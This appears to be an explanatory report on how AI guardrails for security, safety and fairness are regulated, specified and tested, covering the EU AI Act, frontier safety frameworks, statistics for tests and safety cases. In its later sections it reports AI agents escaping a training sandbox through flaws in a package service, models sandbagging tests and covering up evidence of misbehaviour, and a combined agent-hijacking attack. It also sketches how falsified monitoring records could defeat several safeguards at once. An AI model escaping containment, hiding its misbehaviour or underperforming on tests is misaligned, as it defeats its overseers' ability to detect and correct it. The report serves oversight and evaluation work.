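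In the earlier example with two groups of applicants, the model passed 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Group B's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, half of what the 80% rule requires. Yet the model passed 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of those it passed in each group were qualified. The city makes the employer publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so readers must judge whether the difference is unjustified.

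The federal government has attacked other state rules for demanding too much fairness. In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, Trump objected that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. The objection has some merit where groups have different base rates, because equal pass rates would then make a pass less informative for one group. It is a poor objection to correcting a model that underrates qualified women, because the correction would make the scores more accurate.

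### One European law, with different dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers security, safety and fairness. It excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to the defence department's dispute with Anthropic even if the department had belonged to an EU country.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article lists these safety and security duties together without ranking them.

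A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy based on the code's Safety and Security chapter, defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. But, as another version from METR shows, the sample names only four specific risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer could treat widespread discrimination as a systemic risk, but a small gap in one employer's scores would hardly qualify.

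The Act covers that employer under its rules for "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants. Article 10's data governance rules require developers to examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take measures to correct them. As passed in 2024, the article also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This eases the conflict described earlier between fairness tests and privacy rules.

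Article 15, which Hernandez classed as a security provision, requires defences against data poisoning and hostile inputs. It also imposes a fairness duty by requiring systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later decisions.

The cause of an unfair score affects which article matters most. If a model rejects good candidates from one university because someone poisoned its training data, Article 15 applies directly. If it learned the same preference from old hiring records, the problem falls mainly under Article 10. The applicants are harmed equally in both cases, so the company has to check for both causes.

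The Act doesn't fully solve the problem of responsibility that troubled Britain's human rights committee. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for hiring can become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system, with the duties of that role, but it usually can't inspect the frontier developer's training data. The Act requires the developer to give such companies technical documentation. The company can also test the model's scores, but a summary of the training data may not show why the model scores one group higher.

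The frontier duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

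Between August 2026 and December 2027, the Commission can fine a frontier developer for poor model security, but no authority can fine a company for breaking Article 10 in a hiring system. The Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, not because it ranked bias below security. The maximum fine for either violation is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. European equality and data protection laws already give job applicants some protection in the meantime.

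| Jurisdiction | Security | Safety | Fairness | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre | AI Security Institute, for severe risks and without statutory powers | Courts, the equality regulator and the Information Commissioner's Office | Discrimination and data protection law; no dedicated law on frontier AI |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national security agencies | The same federal bodies for severe risks; states for developers' frameworks and incident reports | Civil rights agencies, courts, states and cities | Civil rights law, export controls and state and local AI laws; federal model testing and the White House accord are voluntary |
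| European Union | Commission for frontier models; national authorities for high-risk systems | Commission for frontier models; national authorities for high-risk systems | National authorities and courts; Commission for systemic risks to fundamental rights | Frontier duties, enforceable since August 2026; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028; existing equality and data protection law. The code of practice is voluntary |

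## How do developers write guardrails down?

Developers write their guardrails down in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a company watches for and the protections it will add if a model acquires one. Laws such as California's make large developers publish a framework, but the developers choose most of what goes into it. A behaviour specification describes how a model should act in ordinary use. The frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and weight security. Most of what the leading companies have written about fairness is in the specifications, which are much harder for a model to fail.

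### What makes a requirement testable

To turn a goal such as "Our model will not help terrorists" into a requirement that a model can fail, a developer has to fill in five fields. The property is what must be true of the system, for example that it gives no usable help with making a nerve agent. The threat model lists the attackers that the guardrail must stop or, if harm can occur without an attacker, describes the conditions of use. The threshold is the result that separates a pass from a fail. The evidence shows which side of the threshold the system is on. The response is what the developer must do after a fail, such as delaying a release.

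METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve developers' frameworks, quotes a policy with unusually precise thresholds from xAI, Elon Musk's company. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, so a reader can tell what would count as failure. But a precise threshold can still be undemanding. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, xAI set the limit for dishonesty at less than 1 in 2, so a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

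### One trigger, two kinds of protection

Nine of the twelve frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger protections. Reaching a threshold means the model is dangerous enough to require those protections, not that it has failed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs safeguards before release and security controls while OpenAI develops it. A Critical model needs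 both during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR compared with the others, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of the misuse levels, DeepMind's staff write a safety case for the model's safeguards, and a governance body must judge it adequate before release. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which resembles OpenAI's High level, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

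Crossing a threshold usually triggers both security for the weights and safeguards on use, such as refusals, filters and account checks. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on use, and all but one, from the South Korean company Naver, include weight security. METR notes that safeguards on use work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Magic, which develops coding models, gives this as its reason for emphasising security. Microsoft calls security "an essential precursor to safe and trustworthy use" and the first priority of its framework.

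Microsoft has in effect made the security-first view company policy. In most of these frameworks, though, the level of security required depends on a judgement about safety. A developer can't decide how strongly to guard a model's weights until it has some idea of what a thief could do with them, so it has to assess the model's dangerous abilities early.

OpenAI has already had to use its highest threshold, Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra, and much of that work stayed paused until the rules were met. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published that September.

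The trigger led OpenAI to act, but the company was still working out what to do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the company first raised the possibility about Astra, still describes the update as a future step.

### Which attackers must the weights withstand?

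For weight security, several developers refer to RAND's five levels, which differ in the strongest attacker each should stop.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Where the frameworks call for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No specific threshold |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | DeepMind: weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | DeepMind: models that greatly speed up AI research |
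| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | DeepMind: models that can replace teams of AI researchers. Anthropic, as advice to the whole industry: novel chemical and biological weapons, and automated research |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Neither company names it |

DeepMind reserves its strongest protection for automated research and recommends only level 2 for a model that could help with weapons. It worries that automated research could lead to other powerful models, which somebody might develop or spread unsafely.

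Developers mostly describe their current security by the attackers they expect to stop, without claiming a RAND level. xAI claimed it could prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". For a high-risk model, Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. None of these claims covers a state that specifically targets the company. They correspond roughly to level 3, where the outside assessment mentioned earlier also put the leading developers in mid-2026.

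In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 to exclude sophisticated insiders and employees working for a state, so the standard arguably falls a little short of level 3. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. This reasoning challenges the security-first view because it implies that improving filters reduces the danger more than protecting the weights does. The argument is weaker if a thief publishes the weights, because many people would then have access to the unguarded model.

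### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a novice make a known weapon, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic could test whether new filters meet this minimum by running them and the old ones against the same attacks. For more capable models, the strictest standards are now recommendations. For example,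 a developer "should make a strong argument" that even teams backed by leading states could not use its model or stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

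Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all its competitors. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety, in which case Anthropic will match them. No promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to neglect safety would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

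So the rewrite weakened the response field. It strengthened the evidence field somewhat, since Anthropic must now publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, though a trust that helps govern the company can also demand a review. By Anthropic's definition, the research threshold is met if models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the overall pace of progress.

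The other two companies also make some commitments depend on what rivals do. DeepMind recommends level 4 security for automated research but says the whole field must adopt it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it might release a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would agree on the limits and have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

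### How should a model behave?

A behaviour specification sets out how a model should respond to requests. The stated goals of OpenAI's Model Spec include preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage (OpenAI, 2025). It sets up a chain of command in which OpenAI fixes the outer limits, developers who build on the model can give instructions within those limits, and users can give instructions within the limits set by both.

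In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness is not one of them, though an earlier version had a rule headed "Uphold fairness", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The 2025 wording of that rule called for models to treat similar cases consistently and not to discriminate on protected traits unless the law required it. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two "philosophically and practically similar", so the substance of the rule may well have survived.

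The new version still defaults to objectivity. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user or developer can explicitly ask the model to take a point of view, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the person would like.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training. Under it, Claude should be even-handed by default on contested political and moral questions, which means giving balanced information, using neutral language and generally keeping its own opinions to itself. The constitution lists equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the values Claude should weigh. It also sets a firmer limit, under which Claude should refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against users.

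Even-handedness and fairness are easy to confuse. A model could describe both sides of an immigration debate perfectly well and still score immigrants' CVs too low. The constitution's firmer limit doesn't fit the hiring case well, because the recruiter is the user and the applicant is a third party who never talks to the model. The applicant has to rely on the broader values, which Claude weighs against others.

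These documents set out properties in detail, but they contain no pass mark for unequal treatment. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the new Model Spec. This means that a model can fall short without anything happening. Worked examples could serve as test cases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

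### Why fairness is missing from the frameworks

Only two of the twelve frameworks that METR compared list discrimination as a risk. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at-scale". Both companies are also among the three whose frameworks have no capability thresholds.

That is probably because a framework built around rising capability has no natural point at which a fairness requirement would begin to apply. A model has to be very capable before it can help design a new pathogen, so it makes sense to wait for a sign of that ability before adding protections. A model needs hardly any ability to discriminate, however. In the hiring audits described earlier, the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had the largest gap in favour of White names.

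Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, offers a broader explanation in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that a risk tends to stay in a company's framework if it passes four filters: whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much addressing it would hurt the company's competitive position. Risks that fail become "orphans", which nobody in the company has publicly committed to manage.

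Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in 2023, on a scale from low to critical, and dropped it in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI brought it back as "harmful manipulation", in a separate document written to meet Californian and European requirements. Maynard concludes that it returned because of regulators rather than any sudden change in the danger.

His paper needs checking because he wrote it by extensively revising a draft by Claude Fable 5, whose developer is one of the companies he compares. His sequence of events is correct. OpenAI's 2025 framework has three tracked areas, which don't include persuasion, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four kinds of risk. He is also right that most voluntary frameworks leave out manipulation, but DeepMind is an important exception because it gave manipulation its own threshold in its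 voluntary framework. DeepMind added that threshold after the EU had published its code of practice, so the exception doesn't show that a company would have acted without regulators.

The filters also help explain why fairness is absent, although hiring discrimination passes some of them. It passes the measurability filter fairly well, since anyone can submit matched CVs and count the results, even if people disagree about the best metric. It also passes the audit filter, because New York City already requires such audits. It fails the severity filter, because OpenAI's 2025 framework is limited to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". The losses in the earlier example, $1,100 for each of a million applicants, total about half of one percent of $200 billion.

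The developers defend this narrow scope. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, not grow to cover every obligation. It says it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Fortune reported that the company would handle persuasion by restricting political uses in its terms of service and watching for violations.

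There is a good case for a short list. These frameworks can stop a company from training or releasing a model, which would be excessive for a one-point gap in one employer's shortlists. A long list would also make it easier for staff to treat the exercise as paperwork. But a company can misjudge the size of a harm when it drops it from the list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which could plainly cause severe harm.

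Maynard's more practical concern is that once a risk leaves the framework, the company may still work on it, but without published thresholds, promised responses or a public record of changes. For fairness, a developer could address this by publishing a separate requirement instead of listing unfairness as a catastrophic risk. The requirement could call for a smaller response, such as correcting the model and notifying the customers who use it for hiring.

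### Three requirements for one screening system

The model that screens job applicants needs at least three requirements. The ones below are illustrations, and so are their numbers.

| | Weight theft | Weapon assistance | Unequal shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No outsider obtains a usable copy of the weights | The hosted model gives a novice no usable help with a chemical or biological weapon | Equally qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview, whatever their sex or ethnic group |
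| Threat model | A criminal gang with months to spare, or a dishonest employee | A customer with a science degree, an ordinary account and published jailbreaks, but no copy of the weights | Ordinary use, with real vacancies and honest CVs; no attacker |
| Threshold | Staff notice and stop a staged theft before 1% of the file has left | No tester needs less than 40 hours to find a jailbreak that works on most of a fixed set of forbidden questions | Shortlisting rates for CVs that differ only in the name are within 2 percentage points |
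| Evidence | A staged theft every year by an outside team | Paid attacks by outside experts before each release | Matched CVs, run on the company's own vacancies before first use and after every change to the model |
| Response | Disconnect the servers, and train nothing more capable until a repeat test succeeds | Delay the release until the repaired filter passes | Stop automatic rejections, have recruiters reconsider rejected applicants, and tell the developer |

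Somebody has to choose each threshold and defend it, and the choice can decide the result. With the two-terabyte model and the limit of one megabyte per second from the earlier example, 1% of the file takes about five and a half hours to leave, so staff who check the alarms once a day would fail. Anthropic's newest filter would fail the weapon requirement because an attacker took 30 hours to find a jailbreak that worked on most of the eight test questions, but it would pass with a threshold of 20 hours. GPT-3.5-turbo would narrowly fail the shortlisting requirement, with a gap of 2.12 points between White and Black names.

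The weapon requirement depends on the theft requirement because its threat model assumes that the attacker has no copy of the weights. If that assumption fails, the filter's test results no longer apply. The theft requirement also depends on the weapon requirement, because the developer needs to know how much the model could help a weapon-maker before it can decide whether stopping criminal gangs is enough. The model might even steal its own weights. Anthropic counts AI systems among the insiders it plans to monitor, and after July 2026 it would be rash to leave them out of the threat model.

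The shortlisting requirement barely depends on the theft requirement, because stealing the weights wouldn't change the company's shortlist. It does depend on smaller security measures, such as checking that nobody has altered the company's copy of the model or hidden instructions in a CV. Those measures need their own requirement, with a threat model that includes an attacker. The weapon requirement can also affect shortlisting, because retraining a model to refuse dangerous questions more often may change how it scores people. The company should therefore run the matched CVs again after each update.

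Today's frameworks come closest to completing the weapon column, where they define the property, usually define the attacker, and describe the evidence. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) commits the company to recording the evidence for its safeguards in reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

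Developers often leave out the threshold a safeguard must meet. OpenAI says it will choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but its framework doesn't give the numbers. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't state the level of assurance required, and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. Developers have some reason to keep the details of their tests from attackers, but publishing a pass mark such as 40 hours would reveal little.

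The frameworks describe the attackers who might steal model weights well, but they tend to list practices, such as encryption and access controls, rather than results that a test could check. Anthropic's 2025 standard was better than most in this respect because it called for audits of whether the controls worked and for independent testers to attack them. Developers' response is weakest for the most capable models, where it may depend on what rivals do.

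For unequal shortlisting, the leading developers state a property in their behaviour specifications but leave the other four fields blank. Filling in all four requires both the developer and the screening company. Only the company has the vacancies, the applicants and the power to stop a rejection, but it needs the developer to announce model changes in time for a new test and to keep the old version available if the new one fails. Unless the developer already offers this, the company would have to negotiate for it in the contract.

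## How can anyone check that a guardrail holds?

Somebody has to test the system to find out whether it meets the pass marks proposed for the screening company, such as 40 hours to find a jailbreak or a gap of 2 points between groups. The right test depends on whether the requirement concerns accidents, attacks or unequal treatment.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model gives dangerous help to people who are not trying to get any. Staff draw n requests at random from ordinary traffic and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, for large n,

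p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 results show no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At the 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI reportedly served in 2025, a rate of 0.1% would mean 2 million failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million results with no failures. Reviewers also have to judge every answer, and if they miss half of the failures, the 0.1% limit doubles to 0.2%. The developer has to repeat the test when customers start using the model differently.

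Attackers do not sample at random, but even random attempts are likely to succeed if there are enough of them. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1,000) and 95% in 3,000. The developer was therefore satisfied by about as many clean trials as an attacker would need if the true rate were 0.1%, and a script can send that many attempts in an afternoon unless an account limit stops it. For this reason, the testers described earlier measured the fewest hours or dollars that a working attack takes.

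A fairness test needs enough people in each group to separate a real difference from chance. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two groups' selection rates. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The company needs about 1,560 people per group to detect a gap between selection rates of 45% and 50%, and about 9,800 per group to detect one between 48% and 50%, the 2-point gap in the shortlisting requirement. A company that tests 200 people per group will miss a 5-point gap about five times out of six, so readers learn little from a finding of "no significant difference" unless the company also reports how many people it tested.

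Matched CVs need far fewer cases because the two versions differ only in the name and usually get the same verdict. Suppose that changing the name makes an applicant lose the interview in 6% of pairs and gain it in 1%, again a gap of 5 points. About 220 pairs are then enough. But matched CVs test only the signals that the tester thought to vary, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that models often recognise the simplest matched-CV tests as bias tests.

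### What does a failed attack show?

A successful attack proves that a guardrail can fail, but testers who don't find one have learned only that they couldn't break the guardrail with the access and time they had.

A failed attack should reassure the developer more when the attackers are more skilled. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its filter has a weakness that somebody could find within a month. If a team that would find such a weakness 80% of the time tries and fails, the chance drops to about 17% (0.5 × 0.2 / [0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5]). If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance drops to only 44%. A developer can get some idea of its team's skill by planting a weakness without telling the team and seeing whether they find it.

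When the testers stop also matters. In July 2025, experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. If the experts had stopped at their first conclusion, OpenAI would have had what looked like good evidence that its protections held.

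Outsiders have also attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system. That October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that the developers' own tests had missed, though this does not show that the monitors are useless.

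Since July 2026, OpenAI has also had teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from the sandbox or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These models can make many more attempts than human testers could. But a model may deliberately do badly when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer builds a sandbox because it doesn't fully trust the model, so the model's failure to escape shouldn't reassure the developer much. Reading the model's step-by-step reasoning can help detect sandbagging. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave several outside organisations access to this reasoning so that they could look for sandbagging and scheming.

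*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for turning such tests into evidence. Planning lets the developer state what the guardrail must prevent, and against whom, before anyone attacks it. A developer that waits for the results can pick a pass mark to fit them.

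The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces another paper, which gives an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. The difficult step in any such case is using hours of red teaming to estimate an amount of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year want a model's help with a weapon, that finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours, and that 2% of these people would persist that long. About 20 would succeed. If a better filter raised the time to 80 hours and only 0.5% would persist that long, about five would succeed. The figures for persistence are guesses, and the developer has to redo the estimate whenever somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

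### Audits and break-ins

The usual ways to check protections against weight theft come from ordinary cybersecurity. In a security audit, an auditor compares a company's practices with a list of controls, and might check who can read the weights, whether the company has closed the accounts of people who left, and whether the limits on outgoing data are switched on. In a penetration test, the company hires people to try to break in.

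An audit can cover every control on its checklist but tends to miss problems that are not on it. An auditor visiting OpenAI in June 2026 could have noticed that many test runs shared one credential for the package service, but would probably not have found the unknown flaws in that service that let the agents escape. Penetration testers might have found them, but only if they had thought of the package service as a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend attacking every service that a model could access during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

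The staged theft in the screening company's first requirement also tests whether staff notice the intruders and stop them in time. All these results go out of date when the company changes its network, and a clean result covers only the kind of attacker the testers imitated. For example, a clean result against testers who behave like a criminal gang is little evidence that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service with a recruit on the staff.

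### Proving which model is running

A test result applies only to the system the testers examined. If a provider later retrains its hosted model, or quietly substitutes a smaller one to save money, the customer is relying on results for a different model.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so altering even one of a model's weights changes the hash. A company that runs an open-weight model can compute the hash of its own copy and compare it with the one an auditor recorded to check that the weights match.

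The customer of a hosted model never has the file. One solution is remote attestation, which relies on a processor with a protected area that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The customer sends the processor a random number. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights loaded into the protected area, then signs the hash and the random number with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the auditor's. Because the random number is new each time, the provider cannot replay an old answer.

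This moves only some of the customer's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer, because the chip sits in the provider's building and researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated protections of this kind. The hash also has to cover the filters, standing instructions and tool permissions, since a provider can use any of these to change the system's behaviour without changing the weights.

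A provider could instead produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. The customer would not have to trust a chip. But producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so routine use is impractical for the largest models.

An identity check would let the screening company detect when its matched-CV results no longer apply, but it does not show that the model behaves well.

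### Why formal proof stops at the model's edge

A formal proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. Engineers have proved that some small, critical programs, such as the core of an operating system, do exactly what their specifications require. Researchers have also proved limited facts about neural networks. For a program f that labels pictures, they can sometimes show that no small change to a picture x will alter its label:

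f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε

Such proofs work for networks far smaller than a frontier model, and each covers only the immediate surroundings of one picture.

Language models are much harder to prove things about. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. A proof can cover that many cases at once if the program follows simple rules, but nobody has found simple rules that describe what billions of weights do together. A proof also needs an exact definition of the property the developer cares about, and there is none for a property like "never gives usable help with a nerve agent."

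Proof is more promising for the program around the model, because it doesn't require predicting the model's behaviour. Engineers could prove that the agent wrapper will run only the tools on a fixed list, whatever text the model produces. That would guarantee the limits on tools described earlier, but hidden instructions could still make the model misuse a permitted action, such as scoring an applicant. The guarantee also fails if a permitted tool has a flaw, as OpenAI's package service did.

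### A safety case drawn as a tree

No single method covers a whole requirement, so a developer has to combine results from several. A safety case does this by breaking one main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe safety cases as "an aspirational north star" for training models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI acknowledges it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which automatic graders reward a model for completing tasks, and not to use inside the company or release to customers. The safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* concern whether to deploy a system. Extending the idea to training makes sense because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face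 in July 2026 without having been deployed.

The three parts of the guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring. The tree below arranges their main measures into an illustrative safety case for one training run. The arrangement is not OpenAI's own. Claims marked [W] hold only if nobody has tampered with the weights, and claims marked [M] hold only if nobody has tampered with the monitoring or its records.

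```
MAIN CLAIM: This training run will not cause serious harm
            outside the company
|
+-- A. The model rarely tries to break out
|   |
|   +-- Reviewers removed tasks that reward cheating
|   +-- Graders penalised attempts to exploit the test environment
|   +-- Tests found little misbehaviour                     [W] [M]
|   +-- The model was not just behaving well for the test   [W] [M]
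|
+-- B. A model that tries to break out will fail
|   |
|   +-- The sandbox has no live internet connection
|   +-- Attacks on the sandbox and nearby services failed   [M]
|
+-- C. If a model gets out, staff stop it in time
    |
    +-- A live monitor catches nearly all misbehaviour      [W] [M]
    +-- An alert pauses the run and reaches a person        [M]
    +-- Transcripts show investigators what happened        [M]
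```

Because training changes the weights constantly, a [W] mark here means that the developer has to establish that only the intended training has changed them, and repeat its tests as the run goes on. Under C, the mark refers to the weights of the monitor, which may itself be an AI model in which somebody could have planted a backdoor.

The [M] marks appear under all three branches, so one act of tampering could undermine them all. Suppose each branch has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. If there is also a 1% chance that an agent learns to falsify the records and this defeats all three, the total rises to about 1%, roughly 80 times as high. In October 2026 METR reported that AI models were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat their monitoring tools as critical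 to security and protect them accordingly.

OpenAI's guidelines contain two measures against this. One is to store transcripts so that nobody can edit them, for example in storage accounts where each record can be written only once. The other is to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning could teach the model to conceal its plans, which would leave less for the monitor to detect.

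The guidelines also call for a live monitor with high recall, meaning one that catches a large share of real cases. High recall usually brings false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million agent runs involve misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the other runs. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are real. If every alarm pauses a run, nearly all the pauses will be unnecessary. If staff have to judge each alarm, they may start dismissing them, and OpenAI's staff did allow testing to continue after an alert in June 2026.

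A written safety case at least gives outsiders an argument to examine. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the breadth and framing of its questions. METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. The risk could still be low, but the review shows why a safety case needs a reader who doesn't work for its author, since Anthropic had presumably thought the survey was good enough.

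### How much does an auditor need to see?

Auditors disagree about how much access they need. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, lets the auditor choose new questions, and works whatever the model's design. It also carries less risk than stronger forms of access.

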